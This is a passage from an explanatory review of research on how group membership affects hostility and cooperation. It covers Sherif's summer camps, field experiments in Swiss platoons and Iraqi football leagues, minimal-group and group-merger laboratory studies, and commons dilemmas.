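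| Choices of most disliked boys that went to the other group | 75% | 15% | 95% | 47.1% |
| Unfavourable ratings of the other group | 53% | 4.5% | 76.9% | 22.6% |
| Favourable ratings of the other group | 34.9% | 86.3% | 15.4% | 68% |

The 23.2 per cent that Sherif and colleagues report for the Eagles' final friendship choices seems to be a slip, because their counts, 15 choices out of 56, give 26.8 per cent.

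If the boys had picked friends at random from the other 19, Rattlers would have chosen Eagles 47 per cent of the time and Eagles would have chosen Rattlers 58 per cent of the time. The Rattlers' actual share of choices from the other group was most of the way to that level, while the Eagles' was less than half. The boys' ratings of the other group improved more than their friendships with it. Most rated the other group favourably but still chose friends mainly from their own.

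The Eagles also rated each other less favourably. The share of these ratings in the most favourable category fell from 79.6 to 53.7 per cent, although this drop could be due to chance. Mason, who had led them through the tournament, wanted the Eagles to keep doing things without the Rattlers, and the others followed him less and less.

Sherif and colleagues report that most of the changes in the boys' views of the other group were statistically significant. But their tests treat the boys' choices as largely independent, even though the boys had lived together for weeks and copied each other, as the pencil episode shows. The study had only one pair of groups, and a different pair might have behaved differently. The observers who asked the boys about their friendships had been living alongside them and knew what Sherif expected. Above all, the study had no control group, which would have been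 another pair of hostile groups that spent the same week without any joint tasks.

### Middle Grove, where the plan failed

Robbers Cave was the last of three camps. At the first, in Connecticut in 1949, competition turned the two groups against each other. Bazar recounts in *Journey to Robbers Cave* that the researchers then had the groups join forces against an outside softball team, but that this made peace only for a while. The second camp, at Middle Grove in New York State in 1953, ended before the peacemaking stage.

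At Middle Grove, the team let 24 boys make friends with each other and then split the friends between two groups, the Panthers and the Pythons. In an interview for The Art of Manliness' *The Untold Story Behind the Famous Robbers Cave Experiment*, Perry says the boys competed for knives but cheered the losers and shook hands after games. Staff messed up one group's belongings so that it would blame the other. On the night the winners were announced, a staff member wrecked one group's tent. The other group swore it wasn't responsible, the first group believed them, and both turned on the staff.

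The boys had reasons to be suspicious. Perry writes that they heard a rumour that the camp was an experiment in which they were meant to fight, and that one boy then found a staff notebook full of observations about the groups. When a winning team praised its opponents' sportsmanship, the team's own counsellor called the boys "soft".

Sherif's published explanation was much shorter. Sherif and colleagues say the study had to end because the boys attributed the friction to the camp administration. According to Bazar, Sherif later blamed "unfavorable conditions" and errors of judgement, which obscured the boys' part in ending the study.

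Perry's evidence also has limits. *Behind the mask of science is the art of narrative* (Perry, 2018) explains that the boys' names are blacked out in the archive's notes, that the men she found often remembered little, and that she added some dialogue and feelings to her book *The Lost Boys*. She spoke only to men she could trace who were willing to talk. Still, the evidence for the main events at Middle Grove does not depend on childhood memories. A former staff member told her about the wrecked tent, and Sherif himself admitted that the boys had blamed the adults.

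In *Necessarily collectivistic*, Platow and Hunter (2014) attribute the boys' continued friendliness to the opening days, when they made friends and formed an inclusive sense of "us" that made the later contests feel like sport. They add that an independent replication by Tyerman and Spencer in 1983 also produced friendly competition. This would be good evidence that a shared identity can protect people against rivalry between subgroups.

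Early friendships may have helped prevent conflict at Middle Grove, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the 1949 camp also began with a period for making friends and still ended in hostility. The staff were probably another part of it, because they gave the boys a common opponent. According to self-categorization theory, such a third party can unite two groups.

The Middle Grove experiment undermines the idea that competition for a prize inevitably makes groups hostile. It is weaker evidence about ordinary competition, because people who suspect that someone is trying to make them fight have a reason not to fight that competitors usually lack.

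### What the camps cannot separate

Despite these objections, Robbers Cave is reasonable evidence that joint tasks can help groups that have recently been fighting. The same boys went from burning each other's flags to sharing a prize within about a week, so their personalities or upbringing cannot explain the change. Friendly mixing on a large scale also first appeared during the joint task at the water tank. The team never compared joint tasks with the alternatives, so the study does not show that they work better.

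It also does not show why the tasks helped. Between the tournament and the bus ride home, the boys stopped competing for prizes, worked towards shared goals and spent far more time together. They may also have begun to see themselves as one group. Any of these changes could have made them friendlier.

Ending the competition did not end the hostility right away, since the insults continued for at least two days. But anger can take longer than that to fade, and Sherif's team had no second pair of groups to show whether it would have faded on its own. The effect of time spent together is even harder to rule out. Most of the early contacts lasted less than an hour, while at the lake the boys cooked, swam and pulled the truck together for most of a day. A holiday at the same lake without any staged emergencies might have had some of the same effect.

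The boys showed hints of a new common identity. After the truck started, a Rattler shouted that "we" had won the tug-of-war against it, and an Eagle repeated his words. But nobody measured how strongly the boys identified with the camp as a whole, and the separate queues suggest that they still felt like Eagles and Rattlers. A dual identity would fit this evidence better than a single shared one.

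Even if a common identity formed, it may have formed only after each side had helped because it needed the water, as De Dreu and colleagues would expect. Self-categorization theorists could answer that standing thirsty around the same dry tap had already made the boys one group. The observers' notes fit both accounts. To test which was right, Sherif would have needed several more pairs of groups, some with a shared task and some with only a shared name, but he had almost run out of money. Later researchers tried this kind of comparison in the laboratory.

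### Swiss army platoons

Sherif formed his groups by matching boys on their abilities, but in most real organisations people choose their groups. If friends join the same club and then help each other, their friendship may explain the help better than the club does. Random assignment removes this explanation, and armies sometimes use it routinely.

The economists Lorenz Goette, David Huffman and Stephan Meier studied Swiss army officer candidates in *The Impact of Group Membership on Cooperation and Norm Enforcement* (2006). The army had randomly assigned the candidates to platoons for four weeks of training. In the third week, the candidates played a prisoner's dilemma, a two-person social dilemma, with a partner from either their own platoon or another one. Each player could keep some points or pass them to the partner, who would receive double.

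Three weeks in randomly assigned platoons were enough to make the adult candidates cooperate significantly more with members of their own platoon than with others.

In a second version of the game, a third person could pay to punish the players. The candidates were more willing to punish someone for failing to cooperate when the victim belonged to their own platoon, but they did not punish outsiders out of spite. This fits Brewer's view that people can favour their own group without being hostile to others. It also suggests that membership affects which rules people will pay to enforce, as well as how generous they are.

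The difference between the two kinds of partner could be because joining a platoon made the candidates more cooperative towards its members, or because it made them less cooperative towards everyone else. This matters for an army because platoons are subgroups that need to help each other. The army gains if platoon loyalty adds to cooperation, but it may gain nothing overall if loyalty only shifts cooperation from outsiders to members.

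Random assignment also does not show which feature of the platoon mattered. Its members shared a name, trained together for weeks, and could expect to need each other's help again before the course ended. Goal transformation and bounded generalized reciprocity both predict favouritism under these conditions. A candidate might favour his platoon mates because he cares about them, or because he has acquired the habit of treating them well since they could return the favour.

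### Mixed football teams in Iraq

*Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (2020), by the political scientist Salma Mousa, tested whether joining a new group together could improve relations between people separated by an old and violent division. Mousa organised football leagues for amateur teams of Christians displaced by the jihadist group ISIS. She randomly assigned additional Muslim players to some teams and additional Christian players to the others.

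This is a better comparison than Robbers Cave could offer. Players on the all-Christian teams also trained together, wanted to win, had a team to identify with and played in the same leagues as the mixed teams. The main difference was that players on the mixed teams had some Muslim teammates.

Having Muslim teammates changed how Christian players behaved in and around the league. They were about 26 percentage points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team for a sportsmanship award, and about 13 points more likely to sign up for a mixed team the following season. Six months after the league ended, they were about 49 points more likely to be training with Muslims. The vote is especially informative because loyalty to particular teammates cannot fully explain support for a player on another team.

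Mousa found much less change outside football, with no substantial effect on whether players visited a restaurant in Mosul, a mostly Muslim city, or attended a mixed social event. Their attitudes towards Muslims in general did not change consistently either.

One explanation is that a Christian player may have come to see Muslims in the league as fellow footballers without including the Muslims of Mosul in that group. His Christian identity may also have become more salient than his identity as a footballer once he left the pitch. But the restaurant was also a much harder test than the vote. ISIS had recently controlled Mosul, and a player could trust his Muslim teammates and still prefer not to go there for dinner. Reputation may have mattered too, since other players would notice how he behaved at training but not where he ate.

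Mousa's result is strong evidence that sharing a team can change behaviour, and it shows that the change can outlast the season. It is weaker evidence that cooperation inside one organisation will spread to the wider society. As in the platoons, participants shared both a goal and a team, so the experiment does not show how much effect either would have had alone.

### Training centres in a Spanish mentoring programme

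In the studies described so far, belonging to the same group made people more cooperative. Espín, Espinosa and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting identities and cooperation between groups*, found no such effect on average among 194 users of a mentoring programme in Andalusia that helps young adults at risk of social exclusion find work. Of these participants, 112 had grown up under legal guardianship, which carries a stigma in Spain, and 82 had not.

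Each participant played a prisoner's dilemma twice for lottery tickets, once with an anonymous partner from the same training centre and once with a partner from another centre, in random order. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the 14 centres, so this study provides weaker evidence about the effects of membership than Mousa's or the platoon study.

They scored a person as 1 for cooperating only with the partner from their own centre, −1 for cooperating only with the outsider, and 0 for treating both alike. The average score was 0.005, not distinguishable from zero (p = 0.90). About 68 per cent treated both partners alike, and the rest split evenly between favouring their own centre and favouring the other. The standard error was 0.045, so the data are still compatible with people cooperating up to about nine percentage points more often with partners from their own centre.

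The average also combines two opposite patterns. Participants could see who else from their centre was in the room, and so could guess how likely their partner was to have grown up in guardianship. When more of the others shared their background, participants who had grown up in guardianship favoured their own centre less, and the other participants favoured it more. For both groups, the estimated difference between a room where nobody else shared their background and one where everyone did was about half a point on the scale from −1 to 1.

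Both kinds of participant were less willing to favour their own centre when the partner from that centre was more likely to have grown up in guardianship. People with this background cooperated about as often as everyone else, so participants were wrong if they expected less cooperation from them.

This result does not fit a simple rule that people favour whichever group they belong to. Tajfel and Turner knew that members of low-status groups sometimes disparage their own group, and something similar may have happened here. Participants may also have cooperated less because they expected a stigmatised partner to do the same. Espín and colleagues did not measure these expectations or how strongly participants identified with either group, partly because asking about guardianship would have drawn attention to a stigma they had ethical reasons not to mention.

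Each additional ten weeks in the programme was associated with a rise of about 0.06 in favouritism towards the centre among people who had grown up in guardianship, and a fall of about 0.07 among the others. The first group may have come to feel that they belonged there, while the second may have come to see other users as rivals for the same jobs. But people who stay for a year probably differ from those who leave after a month, so time in the programme may not explain the pattern. The researchers also found no sign that the guardianship divide had a weaker effect among long-standing users.

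Organisations cannot assume that a new common group will replace older divisions. Users of a training centre share a place and a purpose, but they also bring other identities, which can determine whom they are willing to help. Teammates in Mousa's study had a goal they could reach only together. Users of the centres may not have such a goal, and job seekers at the same centre may want the same vacancy.

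### Real groups and unknown mechanisms

Groups in these settings have histories and reputations, and their members sometimes have to live with each other after the researchers leave. This makes the favouritism in the Swiss platoons harder to dismiss as a laboratory artefact, although the candidates showed it in a game for points. Sherif and Mousa also observed behaviour that mattered to people outside any experimental game, such as sharing prize money or choosing whom to train with.

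The richness of these field settings also makes the mechanism hard to identify. Soldiers who live together for three weeks usually learn to rely on one another as well, and football teammates who play a season together also want to win. These factors are much easier to separate in a laboratory experiment with strangers.

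## Laboratory experiments on creating and merging groups

Henri Tajfel and three colleagues created minimal groups to test whether membership alone changes how people treat each other (*Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, 1971). Other psychologists later asked whether merging two laboratory groups would stop members from favouring their original group.

### Minimal groups

Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas describe the procedure in *Minimal Group Effect*. Boys aged 14 and 15 guessed how many dots were on a screen, or said which paintings by Paul Klee and Wassily Kandinsky they preferred. The experimenters then told each boy in private which group he belonged to. They said the groups were based on the boys' answers, but they had assigned everyone at random.

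Each boy then divided money between two other people by picking one pair of amounts from a printed row of pairs, called a *matrix*. His choices did not affect his own earnings.

*Social Categorization and Prejudice* (Brown, 2011) reproduces two of the matrices. In the simpler one, every pair added up to 23 points, so the boys could decide only how to split them. More than 70 per cent favoured their own group. The average choice gave a member of the boy's own group 13 or 14 points and a member of the other group 9 or 10.

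The other matrix made favouritism expensive for the group. A boy in the Kandinsky group would have seen these options:

| Choice | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klee member (other group) | 25 | 23 | 21 | 19 | 17 | 15 | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Kandinsky member (own group) | 19 | 18 | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

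A boy who wanted the most money for his own group, or for both recipients together, would pick choice 1. One who wanted equal shares would pick choice 7. One who mainly wanted his group to be ahead would pick choice 13, which gives his group's member only 7 points and the outsider 1. The average choice fell between 7 and 8, so the boys gave members of their own group six or seven points fewer than choice 1 would have.

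The same average would result if eleven boys in twelve chose equal shares and the twelfth chose the widest lead, so it does not show that most of the boys wanted to beat the other group. To help separate these motives, the experimenters gave each boy the same matrix again with the group labels swapped. Choice 1 then gives his own group both the most money and the largest lead. A boy who wants equality still picks choice 7, while one who wants his group to be ahead switches from the right half of the matrix to the left.

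From these comparisons, *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* reports that the total paid to both recipients had no significant effect on how the boys divided the money. The amount their own group received had some effect, and how much more it received than the other group had the clearest effect. But Open Textbooks for Hong Kong notes that when both recipients belonged to the same group, whether the boys' own or the other, the boys gave them roughly equal amounts.

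Goette, Huffman and Meier note that random assignment lets researchers attribute the favouritism to group membership itself. Membership could cause favouritism in several ways, however. Tajfel and his colleagues suggested in 1971 that the boys were following a general social norm about how to treat out-groups. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues report some support for this from later experiments, in which reminders of loyalty or competitiveness increased favouritism and reminders of equality reduced it.

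Brown instead links favouritism to the way people perceive categories. In a 1963 experiment by Tajfel and Wilkes, participants estimated the lengths of eight lines. When the four shorter lines were labelled A and the four longer ones B, they saw the gap between the longest A and the shortest B as about twice its real size. Brown suggests that the boys did something similar with money, making the two groups distinct by using the only information they had. This could explain why they gave the groups different amounts, but not why they gave their own group more.

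A label can be enough to make group members favour each other, even without the shared fate that Sherif's followers might think necessary. Brown describes an experiment in which Rabbie and Horwitz divided Dutch schoolchildren at random into "green" and "blue" groups. At first, they found that children rated their own group more favourably only when a coin toss decided which group would win transistor radios. But when they repeated the control condition with more children, they found favouritism there too. Sharing a win or a loss probably still strengthens the effect of the label.

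### Favouritism when it costs money

In *Group Identity and Social Preferences*, Chen and Li (2008) tested whether people still favour their own group when they have to pay for it. More than 560 people, mostly students, took part at the University of Michigan. In the main version of the experiment, participants joined a Klee or a Kandinsky group according to their taste in paintings. They used an online chat to help their group identify the painters of two more pictures, and then divided tokens between other people, much as the boys in Tajfel's experiments had.

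Finally, they played a series of two-person games for money. In each game they stated what they would do with a partner from their own group and with one from the other group. Control participants played the same games without groups.

Chen and Li used the choices of the second player, B, to estimate how much weight, w, she put on the payoff of the first player, A:

B's utility = w × A's payoff + (1 − w) × B's payoff.

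They let w take one value when B earned more than A and another when she earned less. They call a positive weight on a poorer partner *charity* and a negative weight on a richer one *envy*. Giving up a dollar lowers B's utility by 1 − w, and each dollar A gains raises it by w. As long as B stays ahead, she should therefore give up a dollar if A gains more than (1 − w)/w dollars from it.

| A's group | Weight on A when B is ahead | What A must gain for B to give up $1 | Weight on A when B is behind |
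|---|---|---|---|
| Same as B's | 0.474 | $1.11 | −0.008 |
| No groups (control) | 0.427 | $1.34 | −0.049 |
| Other group | 0.323 | $2.10 | −0.112 |

Chen and Li estimated that participants' charity was 47 per cent greater towards a member of their own group than towards an outsider, and that their envy was 93 per cent smaller. They could not distinguish envy towards a richer fellow member from zero. Envy was weak even towards outsiders. By their estimates, a participant would give up a dollar to hurt a richer outsider only if the outsider lost about $10 or more.

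These results fit the idea of goal transformation but also suggest a correction to it. In the simple formula for the nested dilemma, a player who cares about the group contributes even when she is sure that nobody else will. Chen and Li's participants, however, cared about a fellow member's earnings only while they were ahead of that member. By these estimates, a player who contributes while the others keep their money would soon fall behind and stop contributing. Even people who care about their group may therefore need to trust the other members to contribute, although it is uncertain how well estimates from two-person games apply to groups of six.

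Participants were also about 19 percentage points more likely to reward a partner's good behaviour if the partner belonged to their own group, and about 13 points less likely to punish bad behaviour. The further a reward would leave participants behind their partner, the less likely they were to give it, and this effect was stronger with fellow members than with outsiders, which doesn't fit the finding of weaker envy within the group. People are also not always more lenient towards their own group. Chen and Li cite a bargaining experiment by McLeish and Oxoby in which participants punished unfair offers more harshly when they came from their own group.

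The Swiss platoon study left open whether membership adds to cooperation or only moves it from outsiders to insiders, and the controls help answer this. Players matched with a fellow member earned slightly more than the controls, but the difference could be due to chance. Players matched with an outsider earned significantly less than the controls. Dividing these people into groups therefore damaged dealings between the groups more than it improved dealings within them. This result fits poorly with Brewer's view that favouritism is mostly extra help for insiders, though people can withhold help from outsiders without being hostile to them.

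Chen and Li then removed parts of the procedure to see what had produced the favouritism. Assigning people to groups at random produced as much favouritism as assigning them by their taste in paintings. Chatting raised participants' reported attachment to their group by about one point on a ten-point scale, but clearly changed behaviour in only one of the 24 games. Participants still showed favouritism when they neither chatted nor divided tokens before the games. In that version, 56 per cent treated the two kinds of partner differently, compared with 39 per cent in the full version. Chen and Li suspect that the effect of a new label fades within the hour.

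A label alone can produce costly favouritism, but evidently not in every game played for money. Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini found no significant favouritism between minimal groups in a prisoner's dilemma, but they did find it when they made the groups more salient. In a repeated public goods game, Eckel and Grossman found that naming teams did not overcome self-interest, whereas having the members solve problems together increased cooperation.

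### Merging two groups

If a trivial label can make people favour their own group, a new label might make them favour former outsiders too. The psychologists Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio developed this idea into the *common in-group identity model*. They predicted that people who come to see two groups as one (*recategorization*) will like the former outsiders more. Dovidio, Gaertner and Shnabel (2009) distinguish four ways in which people can see the members of two groups: as two groups, as one group, as two subgroups within one group, or as separate individuals. Pointing out a membership that everyone already shares, such as a school or a company, can encourage a common identity, as can giving the groups a common goal or fate.

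In *Reducing Intergroup Bias*, Gaertner, Mann and colleagues (1989) tested the model with 360 students in sessions of six. Each session began with two groups of three meeting separately. Each group chose a name and ranked items salvaged from an imaginary plane crash by their usefulness for surviving a Minnesota winter. The experimenters then brought the two groups together in one of three ways.

| | Two groups | One group | Separate individuals |
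|---|---|---|---|
| Seating | Each group on its own side of a table | Members of both groups alternating round a table | Six tables, with everyone's back to the centre |
| Names | The two original names | A new name for all six | A nickname for each person |
| Discussion | Each group explained its ranking | All six agreed on one ranking | Each person explained a ranking |
| Condition for entering a $10 lottery | Beat the other group of three | Beat another group of six elsewhere | Beat the other five people |
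| Participants who saw the gathering as intended | 80% | 72% | 68% |

Both alternatives reduced bias compared with the two-groups condition. Participants in the one-group condition liked the former outsiders more, while those in the separate-individuals condition liked their own former partners less. If people rate their own group 6 out of 7 and the other group 4, raising the other group's rating to 5.5 or lowering their own group's to 4.5 would shrink the gap to half a point, but only raising the other group's rating would mean that people liked each other more. A manager who reduced favouritism by breaking up departments and treating everyone as an individual might therefore lose goodwill within the departments without gaining any between them.

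Seating, names, discussion and payoffs all changed together, so the experiment does not show that the new identity caused the improvement. The groups competed for a prize in the two-groups condition, whereas in the one-group condition they were allies against a third party and the experimenters told them they had won. Winning could have made them like each other regardless of whether they saw themselves as one group.

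Gaertner and colleagues expected this objection, so they also compared participants in the same condition who saw the gathering differently. This removes the differences between conditions, but people may feel part of one group because they already like the others. In another experiment, Gaertner and Dovidio varied the seating of two groups of four. The more the members were mixed around the table, the more they felt like one unit and the less bias they showed. This experiment did not depend on changing who won the prize, so it is better evidence that people's view of the group matters. However, sitting beside someone also makes it easier to get to know them.

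Sherif's joint tasks at Robbers Cave combined working together with needing the same result. *Reducing intergroup bias* (Gaertner, Dovidio and colleagues, 1999) varied these two elements separately. Interaction between the groups reduced bias in how participants rated each other. Common fate, where the groups win or lose together, had a subtler effect. Combined with interaction, it reduced bias in participants' facial expressions as they listened to members of the two groups.

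The most important route was again a change in how participants saw the gathering. They came to see the two groups as subgroups of a larger one, rather than as a single undivided group. This supports the model but also suggests that people can become less biased without giving up their original group.

### When merging backfires

People may value what makes their group different and resent a merger that seems to erase it. In an experiment published in 2000, Matthew Hornsey and Michael Hogg studied humanities students and maths and science students at an Australian university. They emphasised only the shared university identity to some students, and both the university and the field of study to others. Students in the university-only condition showed more bias between the two fields. Hornsey and Hogg argued that emphasising only the shared identity had threatened the distinctiveness of the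 smaller groups, which their members then defended.

Amélie Mummendey and Michael Wenzel identified another problem, *in-group projection*. Members of a subgroup tend to assume that their own traits are typical of the larger group, and then judge other subgroups by that standard. Suppose a company's designers think a good employee is inventive, while its testers think a good employee is careful. As long as they see themselves as separate professions, each can regard the other as merely different. Once they see themselves as one group, each judges the other by its own idea of a good employee, so the designers find the testers timid and the testers find the designers careless.

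Research in Germany supports the first step of this argument. Sven Waldzus and colleagues compared pairs of subgroups, such as primary and secondary school teachers, and found that members of each subgroup saw their own as more typical of the larger group than the other subgroup's members did. In a study of White Americans after Hurricane Katrina, Dach-Gruschow and Hong found that participants who identified simply as American were more likely to blame the victims, many of whom were Black, than those who identified as White or European American. This also fits the theory, because some of these participants may have taken "American" to mean people like themselves.

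Projection depends partly on how people picture the larger group. When Waldzus and colleagues had German participants think about Europe's diversity, the participants saw Germans as less typical of Europeans. A common identity is therefore probably safer if it allows for more than one kind of good member.

### Dual identity

Researchers have proposed dual identity as a remedy for both problems. If people can remain designers while also belonging to the company, the merger threatens them less. Hornsey and Hogg's experiment directly supports this, because students showed less bias when they had both identities in mind. The 1999 experiment by Gaertner and colleagues is consistent with this, since interaction reduced bias mainly by leading people to see two subgroups within one group.

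Results outside the laboratory are less consistent. Gaertner, Dovidio and others found that students at a multi-ethnic high school who felt both American and part of an ethnic group showed less bias. But in stepfamilies and among bankers whose employers had merged, a stronger sense of being two subgroups within one group was associated with more conflict or bias. This may be because students expect ethnic groups to go on existing inside a school, while people in a merged bank may see continued loyalty to the old firms as a sign that the merger is failing. Bankers whose new colleagues had treated them badly might also have kept identifying with their old firm, in which case the bias came before the dual identity.

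Dual identity may not prevent in-group projection either. Wenzel and Mummendey found that people who identified strongly with both their subgroup and the larger group were especially likely to see their subgroup as typical of the larger group. This makes sense because people who care about both groups have the most reason to believe that the two stand for the same things. The laboratory evidence still gives some reason to keep subgroup identities when merging groups, but dual identity works best if neither subgroup defines the larger group.

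### People who share one group but not another

Two people can also belong to different groups in one respect and the same group in another, as when a designer and a tester both work in the Munich office. Psychologists call this *crossed categorization*. Brown describes an experiment by Deschamps and Doise in which boys and girls played games at a table. When the boys sat together on two sides and the girls on the other two, each sex thought it had done better. In another condition, the experimenters gave red pens to the boys on one side and the girls next to them, gave blue pens to the rest, and called them the Reds and the Blues. The bias between the sexes disappeared.

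In later experiments, bias usually shrank against people who shared one of a participant's two groups, but often grew against people who shared neither. With real categories, one division may matter more than the other. Cantonese children in Hong Kong, for example, liked Indian children of their own sex at least as much as Cantonese children of the opposite sex.

Nearly all of this evidence, like the evidence on merging groups, consists of ratings. People can rate someone as likeable without giving up any money, whereas giving a dollar to the whole group in the nested dilemma costs the giver 33 cents. *Cooperation and crossed categorization in a minimal group context* (Imada, Ito and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1996 experiment in which people's ratings of the groups did not match how they allocated money between them.

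Allocations that cost the chooser nothing are also a weak guide to how people choose when their own money is at stake. When Chen and Li's participants divided tokens between a member of their own group and an outsider, they gave the group member more, with a difference of about a third of the total. But in the games that followed, where choices affected their own earnings, most participants treated both kinds of partner alike.

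Imada and colleagues therefore measured cooperation directly. They gave American students two minimal group memberships, one supposedly based on their taste in paintings and the other on how they estimated dots. The students then imagined having 300 cents and decided how much to send to a partner, who would receive double that amount. They made this decision for four partners and said how much they thought each partner had sent them.

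| Groups the partner shared | Average amount sent | Average amount expected |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 209 cents | 201 cents |
| Dot group only | 181 cents | 165 cents |
| Painting group only | 170 cents | 153 cents |
| Neither | 168 cents | 145 cents |

Bounded generalized reciprocity seemed to predict that sharing one group would be enough, since everyone in it belongs to the same network of mutual help. Social identity theory predicted that cooperation would rise gradually as partners shared more groups, and the averages fit this pattern better. Cooperation was clearly highest when partners shared both groups, but it is less certain that sharing just one increased it. Sharing only the painting group made no detectable difference. On average, partners who shared one group received significantly more than complete outsiders only when the researchers combined the two types of single-group partner,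 in an analysis they had not planned.

Sharing only the painting group added 2 cents and sharing only the dot group added 13, whereas sharing both added 41. The paper describes the two memberships as additive, but these figures suggest that each had a much larger effect when the partner also shared the other. An organisation that mixes its departments across offices may therefore gain little cooperation between colleagues who share only an office.

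The results for motives favoured the rival theory. Students who identified more strongly with their groups did not favour fellow members more, but students generally sent more to partners they expected more from, which fits the part of Yamagishi's theory about expectations. However, they reported these expectations after deciding what to send, so some may have adjusted them to justify their choices.

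The students also knew that the money was imaginary. Imada and colleagues cite research in three countries in which real payments did not change the amount of favouritism in a prisoner's dilemma. The differences in how much students sent to different partners are therefore more believable than the amounts themselves, since a student who imagines sending a complete outsider 168 cents may well send less when the money is real.

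## Laboratory experiments on self, subgroup and collective interests

Imada and colleagues measured cooperation with one partner at a time. Psychologists have also studied how identity affects cooperation within whole groups, first with a single shared resource and later with subgroups.

### Conserving a shared resource

A *commons dilemma* is a social dilemma about taking from a shared resource. *The Drama of the Commons* (2002) illustrates it with Garrett Hardin's parable of herdsmen who share a pasture. Each herdsman gains by adding sheep, but if they all add sheep, they may ruin the pasture.

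Kramer and Brewer (1984), in *Effects of Group Identity on Resource Use in a Simulated Commons Dilemma*, had 172 undergraduates draw points from a shared pool. Each student worked alone at a computer and believed that five other people were drawing on the same pool, though three of the five did not exist. The task was to collect as many points as possible while making the pool last as long as possible. The researchers invented the feedback about the group's behavior so they could make the pool seem to run low.

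In the first experiment, the researchers told some students that the study compared residents of their small community with people from other areas, which placed all six in one group. They told others that it compared young people with elderly people, which divided the six by age. In the second experiment, the fictitious members were economics students. In the third, the researchers varied whether the members shared a common fate. In all three, students showed the most restraint when the larger identity was salient and the pool was running out.

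In a later study, described by Henry (2000) in *Perceptions of Cooperation in a Longitudinal Social Dilemma*, Brewer and Kramer created a common fate by telling participants that a single lottery would decide how much money everyone received per point. This method creates a group without changing the temptation to take too much, because an extra point is worth the same on average whether members share one lottery or have separate ones. Participants who shared a lottery reported stronger identification. Sherif's joint tasks may have changed how the boys saw themselves, but they also changed what the boys needed from each other.

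The students' restraint when the pool ran low fits goal transformation better than trust. A shrinking pool suggested that the others were taking too much. People who cooperate only because they trust others to do the same should then have taken more, whereas people who cared about the group had a stronger reason to hold back. However, some students may have held back because they thought the others would soon have to cut back too.

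In the later study, published in 1986, Brewer and Kramer found limits to this effect. They had 88 students either take from a common resource or contribute to one, in small or large groups, with an individual or a collective identity salient. The two tasks had equivalent final payoffs, but students kept more for themselves when they had to contribute. Contributors also kept more in large groups than in small ones, while group size made no difference to how much the other students took.

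As the resource ran low in large groups, collective identity had opposite effects on cooperation in the two versions. A person may see restraint as a duty to the group but think that one contribution to a large fund is too small to matter. This would explain the effect of group size on contributions, but not why a collective identity would make people keep more. A manager therefore cannot assume that a message persuading people to use less of a shared budget will also persuade them to pay into one.

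### Changed goals or greater trust

The psychologists David De Cremer and Mark Van Vugt (1999) tested whether identifying with a group makes people care more about it or trust it more. They relied on differences in *social value orientation*, the weight people usually give to others' outcomes. Researchers measure this by asking people to choose between imaginary payments, such as taking 500 points and giving a stranger 500, or taking 560 and giving the stranger 300. People who mostly choose options like the first are called *prosocial*, and those who usually look after themselves are called *proself*.

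If shared identity increases cooperation by building trust, it should mainly affect prosocial people, who want to cooperate but may fear that others will exploit them. If it works by changing people's goals, it should have more effect on proself people, whose goals have more room to change. De Cremer and Van Vugt found the second pattern, with stronger identification raising contributions among proself participants but making little difference to prosocial ones.

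This supports goal transformation, with two reservations. Prosocial people tend to give more already, so they have less room to increase. Proself people should also respond most to a belief that the group will reward or punish them, so Yamagishi's explanation could also account for the pattern if the groups were real enough to activate habits about reputation.

In *Managing diversity by creating team identity*, Eckel and Grossman (2005) studied how much experimenters must do to create a group identity. They used a team production setting, where members can shirk and still share what the others produce, and tried several ways to strengthen identification with teams created for the experiment. Joint problem-solving worked, but a team name alone did not.

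This seems to conflict with Kramer and Brewer, who found that even a minimal basis for a shared identity increased restraint, possibly because their students took from a pool they could see running out, while Eckel and Grossman's participants had to contribute. Brewer and Kramer's 1986 results suggest that this difference matters.

Besides strengthening a group label, however, joint problem-solving lets people see that their teammates are competent and willing to work, so they may contribute more because they expect more in return. It can also give them a chance to talk.

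### Promises as an alternative explanation

Talking is one of the most reliable ways to increase cooperation in a social dilemma, and Robyn Dawes at first attributed its effect to group identity. In an experiment he published with two colleagues in 1977, groups discussed the dilemma, discussed something irrelevant or did not talk, and members then chose anonymously whether to cooperate. The cooperation rate was 74 per cent after relevant discussion and 35 per cent after irrelevant discussion. Dawes argued that only talking about the dilemma had created a group identity, but he had not measured identity.

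Discussion may also raise cooperation because it lets people promise to cooperate. In a 1983 study by van de Kragt, Orbell and Dawes, groups that discussed the dilemma worked out the smallest number of contributors they needed and agreed who would contribute. In 1988 the same researchers found that promises raised cooperation only when every member of the group made one.

Henry considers an experiment by Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland (1994) the most compelling evidence for this explanation. They reasoned that people who cooperate because they care about the group should stop when their contribution can hardly help it, while people who cooperate because they promised to should continue. Participants cooperated even when their contributions could do little good. Discussion still had an effect after the researchers controlled for measured identification.

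In 1996, Bouas (who later published as Henry) and Komorita repeated the comparison between relevant and irrelevant discussion, this time measuring identification. Any face-to-face conversation produced strong identification, but only conversation about the dilemma increased cooperation. This contradicts Dawes's claim that people must discuss the dilemma to form a group identity. It also shows that people can report identifying strongly with a group without giving it any more. Similarly, Chen and Li found that online chat raised attachment to a group but barely affected choices.

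In the 1996 experiment, participants' expectations of cooperation from others best explained their own choices. But they reported these expectations after choosing, so some may have been justifying what they had already done.

Laboratory groups may not last long enough to test the effects of identity fairly, so Henry also studied 119 students in an organisational psychology course. They met for seven weeks in groups of three or four, either in person or by computer. From the second week, each group wrote a weekly essay that counted towards its members' grades. A student could do very little and still receive the group's mark. Afterwards, the members rated one another's contributions.

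These ratings rose slightly during the course, from about 5.1 to 5.3 on a seven-point scale, but identification did not. Groups with high early ratings also tended to have high later ones. After Henry controlled for early ratings, early identification explained almost none of the remaining differences in later ratings.

Controlling for early cooperation weakens this evidence against identity. Groups that identified more strongly in the early weeks also received higher early contribution ratings, with a correlation of 0.54. If identification increased cooperation in those weeks and students then kept up the habit, the control would have hidden that effect. Henry also did not record whether students made promises, so her finding that cooperation persisted does not directly support the theory that promises caused it.

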